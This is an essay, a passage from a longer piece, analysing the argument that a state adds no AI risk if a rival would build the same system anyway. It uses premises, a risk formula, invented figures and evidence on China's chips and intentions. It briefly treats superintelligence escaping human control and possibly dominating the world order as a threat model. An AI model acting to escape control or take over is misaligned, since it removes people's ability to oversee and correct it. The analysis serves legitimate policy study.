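# "If we do not build it, a rival will": whether replaceability removes a state's share of AI risk

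## The claim and who makes it

In AI policy, the replaceability argument is the claim that a country adds no danger by building a dangerous AI system, because a rival would build the same system if that country held back. Politicians and company executives use this argument, or something close to it, to justify national AI programs and to reject limits on them. They rarely state it in full, and more often warn that a pause would hand the lead to China, leaving listeners to infer what that implies about risk. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, gave one of the plainest published statements of the argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," he wrote, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

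Whether the argument works matters a good deal, because a government that accepts it can believe that advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe and still regard its own program as harmless, on the grounds that stopping would change nothing.

### The frontier and the risks

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 the companies at or near it are mostly American (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them) or Chinese (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai). In September 2026 the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, quoted JPMorgan as judging that the summer's releases from Moonshot and Z.ai had come close to the American frontier, with the United States still ahead in capability. Both companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The same article cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which puts the performance gap between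 the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, a difference in scores that doesn't show how many months separate the two countries.

Private companies do most of the building on both sides. People who say a state "builds" advanced AI usually mean that it funds, supplies or protects its companies' work, or declines to restrain it.

The argument concerns risks to everyone, whoever builds the AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe two such risks. People could lose control of AI systems far more intelligent than they are, and a contest between the United States and China could end in war. War could start, for instance, because leaders short of time hand nuclear decisions to machines, or because one side fears it is about to lose the balance of power. Amodei adds that terrorists could misuse AI to help them make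 biological weapons and kill millions of people. Rendall and colleagues also list the danger that a rival pulls ahead, but that is a danger to the country that loses and belongs to a different argument, which appears often below.

All of this becomes more serious as AI systems improve. Rendall and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all cognitive work. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 percent. Many researchers now expect AGI within a decade. Some expect superintelligence soon afterwards, because AI systems already do much of the engineering work on their successors and better systems would do more of it. Others doubt this, including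 the law professors Arbel and Tokson, whose *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) points to diminishing returns and to bottlenecks in hardware, industrial capacity and electricity.

A fast enough jump could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Whether such a lead is possible is an open question. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and Arbel and Tokson observe that many Chinese nuclear systems are not networked and so are hard to disable by cyberattack. But a government that believes such a lead is possible, and that coming second means subjugation, will run large risks to come first and will expect its rival to do the same. This belief makes "they would build it anyway" more plausible. It also makes being wrong more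 serious, because a state that did add to the risk would be making something very bad more likely.

### The claim as grounds for national programs

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put AGI at the top of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report asks Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracting authority and funding for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a defense procurement rating that would give the project national priority. It defines AGI as systems that are as good as or better than humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others mean by superintelligence. All twelve members voted for the report, and two of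 them were still arguing for the program to Axios (2025) the following February.

The word "racing" implies that a rival is also pursuing AGI, but the recommendation includes no estimate of global risk and no claim that an American AGI would leave that risk unchanged. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, defended the recommendation to Reuters on the ground that countries that exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the balance of power. This is the disadvantage argument: restraint would leave the state weaker than its rival, whatever happens to global risk. Someone can accept this argument while admitting that their own state's program makes the world more dangerous.

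Most official American statements since then take the same form. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) says that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win it as it won the space race. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan also treats AI as risky, calling for research on controlling AI systems, evaluations of national security risks in frontier models, and "constant vigilance" against misuse and theft. It does not argue that a rival's program makes the American one harmless.

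Officials have been blunter in speech. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying of military AI that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the fit between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. Hegseth thus concedes that speed is also dangerous, but accepts the danger. The same article quotes Vice President JD Vance's worry that Americans who paused for safety could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under Chinese control. His fear makes sense only if China would not pause too. Vance therefore relies on the belief that a rival will build, but he uses it to draw a conclusion about who would rule and does not address how much risk America adds.

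A similar exchange took place in September 2026, just after Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson answered that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, and that the companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI labs to answer for what they create, but also thought it important to stay ahead of China. The Global Times relayed both remarks from Reuters reports. Johnson used the comparison with China to reject a moratorium, but Bessent's position shows that it need not exclude all domestic rules.

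Most of these speakers also believe their own side is ahead. On its website for *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House calls the United States the global leader in data center construction, computing hardware performance and models. The claim that a rival would do the same thing anyway sounds different coming from a leader than from a follower, because the leader reaches each new capability first.

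### The claim as grounds for refusing limits

American officials have given a wider mix of reasons for opposing international limits, and they do not always argue that a rival would build the technology instead. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, Vance raised two objections that do not depend on what China does. He said that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit incumbents and would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The administration quoted him in its plan five months later.

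The plan does bring up China in its passage on international bodies, but as an influence on the rules. Tech Policy Press quotes the plan's complaints about "burdensome regulations" and about vague codes of conduct that promote cultural agendas at odds with American values. The plan's recommended response is to "counter authoritarian influence" in the bodies that set standards. Just Security reads the passage as an allegation of Chinese interference in codes proposed by international organizations such as the United Nations. The worry that a rival will write the rules is a reason to distrust a particular set of rules, but it does not support the idea that limits are pointless because the rival would build regardless.

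That idea plays a larger role in domestic fights over regulation. When Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, the head of a technology trade group called the measure "important in the race against China", as Arbel and Tokson record, and a lobbyist complained that a patchwork of state rules "will only slow us down". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, cited the race as a reason to avoid European-style regulation. Democrats have also invoked competition with China. Senator Chuck Schumer warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere.

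Amodei makes the full argument against an international halt, giving reasons where the politicians mostly assert. He writes that the recipe for powerful AI is "incredibly simple", so several groups would find it, and that the technology's economic and military value is enormous. He adds that there is no meaningful enforcement mechanism, so he cannot see how anyone could persuade authoritarian governments to stop. Together these reasons support a claim about companies (a competitor will fill the gap) and a claim about states (an autocracy will fill it even if all the democracies agree to hold back). The second claim could hold even where the first does not, because a law could stop every American company from filling the gap without restraining a laboratory in Beijing.

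Amodei's position is more careful than his slogan. He says "nearly as fast", which concedes some delay. He also proposes to slow the autocracies by a few years by denying them chips and chip-making equipment, so that the democracies can use the time to build more carefully. If that would work, policy can change when the rival arrives, and the rival is not a perfect substitute. He does not conclude that Anthropic's work adds no risk. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports the chip controls but reads the essay's closing pages as a commitment to racing that rules out nearly everything else. He agrees on this with three other critics of the essay, Oliver Habryka, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt.

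### How the comparison with China became a lobbying argument

American companies were invoking China well before anyone in Washington talked much about superintelligence. *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the history. Lu covers much of it for a general audience in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. She starts in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, argued that restrictions on American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

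Defense contractors then used the comparison to ask for money. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI training, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI three to one. Alex Karp of Palantir said the choice was whether "we own AI" or China and Russia do. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and in this period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale a deal worth $249 million. The timing suggests that lobbying may have contributed to the increase, but it doesn't establish how much.

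The argument changed under President Biden. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. After ChatGPT was released a month later, officials adopted the ideas that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give a lasting advantage to whoever reached it first. Under President Trump the same argument was used to justify deregulation. In January 2025 Wang bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", and in August 2026 Zuckerberg asked for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues report.

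The same premise can support more regulation of exports and less regulation at home, as well as more military spending and a ban on state laws, so people probably invoke it partly because it helps get policies approved. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Lu, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This is a reason to check the premise carefully, but it is not evidence that the premise is false, since a contractor who profits from a fear may still be right about the threat. Lu grants that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Amodei's record also suggests sincere concern, because he has pressed for both regulation and export controls and, by his account, mostly failed to persuade American policymakers of either. Lu discloses an interest of her own. Transformer's main funder, then named Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the think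 tanks and fellowships that shaped the Biden policy.

### The view from China

Official Chinese language is different. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published three days after the American plan, calls AI "an international public good" whose potential people can realize only through "global solidarity". Just Security notes that the plan avoids naming the United States or any other country and favors a widely recognized framework for safety governance. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. Like American talk of dominance, such public statements are weak evidence of what a government would do if its rival stopped.

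The replaceability argument is easy to find in Chinese commentary, with the United States as the rival. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry analyst, told the Global Times that American talk of slowing down was unlikely to become policy, because each company wants its competitors to hold back but intends to continue itself. Ma was explaining American motives and did not offer this as an excuse for Chinese laboratories, but a Chinese official could use the same reasoning as one and cite Speaker Johnson in support.

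## The argument in four premises

The replaceability argument rests on the same four premises whether an American or a Chinese official makes it. From the point of view of a government that wants to build, they are:

1. Substitution: if we do not build this system, a rival will.
2. Equivalence: the rival's system would arrive about as soon as ours and be about as dangerous.
3. Independence: the rival's decision does not depend on what we do.
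4. Responsibility: a state that makes no difference to the risk bears no responsibility for it and has no duty to hold back.

The conclusion is that our program adds no risk and we owe no restraint. Substitution, equivalence and independence are factual claims that together support the first half of that conclusion. Responsibility is a moral claim, and without it a government could prove that its program changes nothing and still owe the world an explanation for taking part.

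The same reasoning appears in career advice. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, a post by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Had she turned the job down, the hospital would probably have hired someone else, so her true impact is fewer than 100 lives saved. 80,000 Hours had made this one of its key ideas and had sometimes used it as a partial defense of taking harmful jobs. It apologizes for that in the post. The reasoning shows that a person's true impact is smaller than their direct impact, but not how much smaller. Even if replaceability halved the impact of a very harmful job, the remaining harm would still be large.

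### What each premise has to mean

The conclusion follows only if the substitution premise means that the rival is certain, or nearly certain, to build. It isn't enough that the rival would like to, or that somebody will some day. Even if Amodei is right that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable" once humanity had invented the transistor, a particular rival might still need another ten years. Any doubt about the rival also weakens the argument. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival would not build, our restraint has the same chance of sparing the world the entire risk.

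If the rival builds in any case, the equivalence premise has to mean that a world with both programs is no more dangerous than a world with only the rival's. In the surgeon's case, it is enough to compare the two candidates, because the hospital has one vacancy and ends up with one surgeon either way. But China will not close its laboratories because the United States has opened one. Even if the rival's system were exactly as dangerous as ours, the premise would be false if two programs give two chances of an accident or if competition makes both hurry.

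Independence is easy to overlook because it concerns something nobody can observe. The argument depends on how likely China is to build if the United States holds back, but analysts can only see what China does while the United States is building. They can count China's data centers and test its models, but they need the independence premise to apply this evidence to a world where the United States holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify the belief that another country is racing, or soon will be, as one of four assumptions behind the case for racing. They object that a state's own conduct influences whether its opponent races. American restraint could also lead a rival to speed up, if the rival saw it as an opening.

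The responsibility premise has to mean that making no difference is enough to cancel both blame and duty. 80,000 Hours offers a counterexample in which a hitman is about to shoot someone. It is still wrong to shoot the victim first, even though the victim would die anyway. This follows from most moral theories in which outcomes are not all that matters. A government that agrees could accept all three factual premises and still not be entitled to say that it owes no restraint. Someone who judges acts purely by their outcomes has more reason to accept the responsibility premise, but even then the excuse is complete only if the act makes no difference at all. A small difference reduces the blame without removing it.

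### The argument in numbers

Counterfactual risk is the risk in the world where a state builds minus the risk in the world where it does not. Let p be the chance that the rival builds if we build, and q the chance that it builds if we abstain. Let r be the chance of a global catastrophe in each case: when both build, when we build alone, and when the rival builds alone. If neither builds, assume that this particular risk is zero. Then:

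Counterfactual risk = [p × r(both) + (1 − p) × r(us alone)] − q × r(rival alone)

The part in square brackets is the risk if we build. The last part is the risk if we don't.

Independence means that p and q are equal. Call that shared chance s, and the formula becomes s × [r(both) − r(rival alone)] + (1 − s) × r(us alone). Unless our program offsets the danger of the rival's, this is zero only if the rival is certain to build (p = q = 1) and r(both) equals r(rival alone). The formula also gives zero in the surgeon's case, where the replacement steps in only because the first candidate declined (p = 0, q = 1) and the two are equally good. But in that case the replacement's choice depends entirely on the first candidate's, and nobody in this debate claims that China would stay out of AI if America built it.

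Some invented figures show how the premises interact. Suppose the rival is 90 percent likely to build if we do and 60 percent likely if we abstain. The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if both build, 10 percent if only we do, and 12 percent if only the rival does. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.145 if we build and 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.072 if we abstain, so our program adds 7.3 percentage points. The table starts from these figures and makes the premises true one after another, keeping r(us alone) at 0.10 throughout.

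| Invented case | p | q | r(both) | r(rival alone) | Counterfactual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.073 |
| Rival's choice does not depend on ours | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.037 |
| Rival is also certain to build | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.030 |
| Our program also adds no danger to the rival's | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |

With these figures, about half of the added risk comes from the rival's response to our choice, and most of the rest comes from having two programs instead of one. Less than a tenth comes from the remaining doubt about whether the rival would build, which is what people usually argue about. Other figures would divide the total differently, so the table doesn't establish the real proportions. It does show that a government could be right that a rival would build anyway and still add a good deal of risk.

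Even a small added risk matters when the possible harm is this large. Suppose a rival is 90 percent likely to build the system whether or not we do, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent whether one or both of us build it. Our program then raises the risk from 9 to 10 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use "catastrophic" for events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad. For an event that kills 100 million, one added percentage point of risk means one million more expected deaths.

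AI developers already make a similar calculation when they assess "marginal risk", which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 paper, defines as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. Transport regulators in Europe similarly require a new system to be no riskier than the existing state of the art. In frontier AI, however, organizations choose different baselines, often their competitors' models. The paper warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the baseline keeps moving and total risk rises undetected. The baseline for counterfactual risk is the world in which the state abstains. A government that uses its rival's latest release instead will find that its own next model adds little risk, and the rival can then say the same about the model after that.

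### What delay is worth

The formula accounts for whether the rival builds but not when, so q is ambiguous unless the claim about what the rival would do includes a date. For example, a rival might be certain to build superintelligence eventually but only 60 percent likely to do so by 2035 (these figures are also invented). One person could then put q at 1 and another at 0.6 without disagreeing.

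Delay is also valuable in itself. Suppose the rival will certainly build the system, but will take two years longer if we abstain. Even if its system is just as dangerous, everyone gets two more years without that danger. If people use the time well, the system may also be safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the problems that matter now.

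Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that speed does damage partly by giving researchers less time to learn from each generation of models before a more capable one arrives. If AI development goes twice as fast, they have half the time. The paper also sets out a reply from defenders of racing, that alignment research may depend on more capable models, both to study and to do some of the research, in which case slowing the frontier slows safety work too. Delay also has drawbacks as well as benefits, and Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

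The length of the delay matters. Amodei's year or two refers to a coordinated slowdown. A single state that held back would gain at most the time its rival needed to reach the same point, which could be much less than a year if the rival really would build "nearly as fast", as he wrote in January. The equivalence premise can therefore be roughly true about when systems arrive, though a delay of a few months would still have some value if it came just before the most dangerous systems.

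### Two other arguments with the same slogan

People who say "if we do not build it, a rival will" often draw a different conclusion, that building makes the world safer because the rival's system would be worse. This is the lesser-evil argument. Amodei writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic, in a piece on two scenarios for 2028, argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, says much of this rests on the belief that, other things equal, it would be good for the United States to be the first country with a decisive strategic advantage. He calls this the "beneficial US hegemony thesis".

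The lesser-evil argument conflicts with the replaceability argument because it works only if the outcome depends heavily on who builds, whereas a perfect substitute would produce the same outcome. Nobody can consistently claim that our program makes no difference to a risk and also protects the world from it. The two claims are consistent only if they concern different risks. Someone might think that an American and a Chinese superintelligence would be equally likely to escape human control, but that a Chinese one, if it stayed under control, would be far more likely to entrench a dictatorship. But anyone who holds this view believes that the American program has large effects, and has to defend those effects instead of denying them.

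The lesser-evil argument can also fail when the rival is more dangerous than we are. If we raise r(rival alone) in the invented figures from 0.12 to 0.20, twice the risk of our building alone, the risk if we build is still 0.145. Building lowers the total only if q × 0.20 is greater than 0.145, so q must be above 0.725. At the original q of 0.6, our program still adds 2.5 percentage points of risk.

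Even this assumes that the world is safer with both programs (0.15) than with the rival's alone (0.20), so that ours somehow protects people from theirs. That might happen if our system helped defend against attacks or if our lead let us set safety standards that the rival followed. If it doesn't happen, and r(both) is also 0.20, q has to exceed 0.95. Since p is 0.9, the rival would have to be less likely to build when we build than when we abstain. Building a careful program does not by itself remove the rival's careless one, so an advocate of the lesser-evil argument should be able to explain how it would reduce the risk.

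The disadvantage argument is instead about the state's own position. President Trump relies on it when he argues that robust regulation of AI would let China seize the advantage. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) reports this position and his rejection at the United Nations of any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. The argument can be sound even if the American program adds a great deal of risk, as long as falling behind would be worse for the United States.

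Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first set out the racers' own view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if it alone holds back. Only the order of the numbers matters. They then lower the score for a two-sided race from 2 to 1, to reflect the catastrophic risks that racing creates. A two-sided race is now worse for both countries, but each still does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0).

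*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a starker version of the argument mathematically. Under some conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region", competition forces companies to deploy AGI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. They rush because deploying first gives a company a low chance of controlling the result, and deploying second gives it none. In the model, competitors always deploy earlier than a planner acting for society as a whole would.

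Even the self-interested case for racing has limits. Mateusz points out that a country could finish a race ahead of China and still be worse off than if there had been no race, because an arms race can harm both sides. The racing country is also exposed to the risk it creates. Rendall and colleagues observe that a superintelligence that escaped control might itself end up at the top of the international order. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure that a country should race even if its opponent is certain to race, and note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance.

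A government that relies on the disadvantage argument should be willing to say that its program may well increase the risk to everyone, and that it accepts this for the sake of its position. Defense Secretary Hegseth came close to saying so about military AI. Most politicians use the slogan without choosing among the three arguments, which lets them use the disadvantage argument to claim urgency and the replaceability argument to deny responsibility for the risk.

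### Why the state's position matters

How replaceable a state is depends on how far it is from the frontier. The replaceability argument is strongest for a country whose best laboratory is years behind, and which funds a model about as capable as one that anyone can already download. Others have already built an equivalent model, so this country's restraint cannot affect their decision. In the formula, p and q are both 1, and r(both) is very close to r(rival alone). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise treats an open-weight release as adding minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

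It still needs checking. According to the same framework, most evaluations do not systematically compare new models with what is already available, and a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm the model could do later. A model that matches an existing one on average may be better at something dangerous, or easier to modify.

The leader's case is different because nobody else has built the system, so q is a forecast of what a rival would do in circumstances that have never arisen. The leader's restraint would also deprive followers of help, such as models whose outputs they can train on and methods they know will work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the American lead. If that is even roughly right,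 the leader is causing part of the rival's speed that it cites as an excuse.

China falls between the leading state and those far behind. It trails the United States on most measures, so a Chinese official can say with some justification that the dangerous capabilities will exist whether or not China develops them. But China is close enough that American politicians constantly cite it as a reason to hurry. A state far behind puts no such pressure on the leader, so it can use the replaceability argument with more justification until it begins to catch up.

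## Would the rival build it anyway?

The substitution premise is a prediction about what China would do if the United States stopped. Somebody in China would have to attempt superintelligence, and would need enough chips, electricity, researchers and money to finish without leading American work to follow. So q, the chance that the rival builds if we abstain, is the chance that China would try multiplied by the chance that it would succeed if it tried. If the first were 80 percent and the second 50 percent, q would be 40 percent, far below the near-certainty the premise requires.

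The Chinese government and Chinese companies may also want different things. A company could build a superintelligence that the government never asked for, as long as the government let it.

### What the Chinese government wants

Beijing's plans are mostly about applying AI. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 prioritizes key AI technologies and "AI Plus", an initiative to spread AI through industry and society, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua that the Iranian newspaper Kayhan relayed in *برگ برنده چین در رقابت جهانی هوش مصنوعی*. In early December 2026, China's industry ministry announced that more than 30 percent of large industrial firms were using AI. *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, adds that the ministry plans work on high-performance chips, basic algorithms and "world models", which learn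 to predict how their surroundings will behave. The ministry therefore cares about frontier research, but none of these goals requires superintelligence.

The Communist Party also wants to stay in charge. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials focused on widespread domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, ties the whole Chinese effort to preserving Party control. A party with this priority has reason to fear an AI system that nobody controls, though it might also want a very capable one that obeys it.

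In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh draws the strongest conclusion from such evidence. He writes that the story of a China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him with approval, and add that AI development does not yet show the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also say that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost nobody outside the West describes AI development as a race.

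China's use of its resources fits this account fairly well. A state determined to build superintelligence would probably concentrate its scarce chips in one or two projects, as the Manhattan Project concentrated physicists. Instead, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai all train their own models. American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog post, finds no equivalent spending in China.

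Some evidence points the other way. *The three main doctrines* cites a trillion-yuan investment announcement by the state-owned Bank of China and a Reuters report that Beijing told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons. Both show that the state treats AI as strategically important, but not that it has a superintelligence program. It is also unclear from the bank's figure how much would go to training frontier models. A secret program would be hard to detect from outside, so the lack of public evidence should lower one's estimate of Beijing's interest, but not to zero.

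Chinese official thinking may also be changing. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. According to Trump, he and President Xi agreed a few days later to work on "joint guardrails" for AI.

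This makes Astral Codex Ten's 2025 claim that the Chinese "don't really believe in" superintelligence look out of date. The effect on whether China would build it is less clear, because leaders who take an intelligence explosion seriously might forbid one, or might decide that China has to be the country that has it.

### What Chinese companies want

The usual evidence that China is in an AI race comes from Chinese companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence, with over $53 billion in investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used Wu's announcement to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

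Wu's statement shows that a large Chinese company is willing to name superintelligence as its goal, but it is weaker evidence of a crash program. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so its data centers can earn money whether or not superintelligence arrives, and a chief executive raising money for them has a strong incentive to describe the goal in grand terms. The sum is also modest compared with the $500 billion planned for Stargate, the American data center project.

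Other companies talk about the method more than the goal. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". Statements like these give jacquesthibs the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they believe AI will match people at most things but don't take seriously the possibility that it will far surpass them. Astral Codex Ten names Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, as a notable exception to Chinese skepticism.

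Whether a company is aiming for superintelligence matters less for q than it seems to. If recursive self-improvement works, a company that automates its own research to get a better chatbot could reach superintelligence without aiming for it. This is one reason evidence about stated goals can neither establish nor refute the substitution premise.

The Chinese government's existing rules might not stop such a company, because they mostly cover what reaches the public. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which compares American and Chinese policy on open-weight models, lists provider duties, security assessments and algorithm filings for AI services offered inside China. A company can train a model long before it deploys one. But a state that watches its technology companies so closely could presumably extend the rules to training if it wanted to.

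A shortage of chips may partly explain why Chinese developers seem less ambitious about frontier AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their interest in other kinds of progress both to Beijing's policy and to constraints on the industry. If those constraints eased, some companies would probably become more interested in the frontier.

In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls it "complete BS" to say that China would not slow down if America did. But evidence that China isn't racing doesn't show that it would stop, and the substitution premise only requires China to keep going. After an American halt, Chinese companies could continue at their present pace, motivated by profit and national pride, and reach superintelligence later than a racing country would.

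### Chips

Whether China could finish building the AI depends above all on computing power. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo traces American export controls partly to "compute governance", the theory that governments can control AI development by restricting hardware.

In 2025 Astral Codex Ten estimated that the United States had about ten times as much total compute as China, which it translated into one to two years of progress. The post also cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China during 2026 if there were no smuggling. The ratio would fall to 10 if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and to about 2 if Washington allowed direct sales of the advanced chips then under discussion. The American agency that polices smuggling had roughly $50 million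 a year for its work on chips.

Washington has since loosened the controls and, as Rendall and colleagues mention, now allows Nvidia to ship its highly capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The ratios above predate this decision, so the true figure for 2026 is probably lower than the most favorable projection. How much lower depends on how many chips China receives.

In 2025 China was very far behind in making its own chips. Astral Codex Ten describes a strategy, which some observers call "fast follow", in which China spends about ten years catching up with American chip production, relies meanwhile on stockpiled and smuggled American chips, and makes up for weaker models by using them more widely. On that schedule China would solve its chip shortage sometime in the 2030s. The December 2026 announcement that the industry ministry would concentrate on high-performance chips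 suggests that the shortage is not over.

One Chinese estimate, by contrast, puts China ahead. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, that gives China 39 percent of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31 percent. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless they measure different things. A national total can include many slower chips spread over many sites, whereas training a frontier model takes very many advanced chips working together. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, still finds China far behind in advanced chips and the memory they need, and treats this gap as what limits China's compute (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, 2026).

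A better objection is that China has done well despite the shortage. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the two countries' frontier models shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while the United States was tightening its controls. Other estimates of the lag are longer, but Chinese models are close. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, points to Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, which the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis ranked fourth of 189 models.

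These results show that China can follow with fewer chips. Leading takes more chips, because a leader also has to run the experiments that fail. Qian reports that compute shortages already leave researchers at Chinese labs less free to experiment with new ideas. The shortages would hurt much more if there were no American results to learn from.

If the United States stopped, though, Chinese developers would still have everything they had learned up to then. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* observes that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

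### Electricity, researchers and money

Electricity is China's strongest advantage. Xinhua says the country generates about a third of the world's electricity, and Qian puts its output at roughly twice America's. Zhou reports a general view in the industry that power has replaced chips as the hard limit on AI expansion. He cites a June 2026 forecast by the consultancy Gartner that data centers worldwide would use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, up 26 percent from 2025.

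Qian disagrees about what this means for China. Industry uses almost two-thirds of Chinese electricity, and surplus power can't replace missing chips, although cheap power makes inefficient ones more affordable to run. Both could be right about different countries. A builder with plenty of advanced chips runs short of power next, which is roughly the American position. China has the power but still lacks enough advanced chips. If its chip industry catches up in the 2030s, the electricity will matter a great deal.

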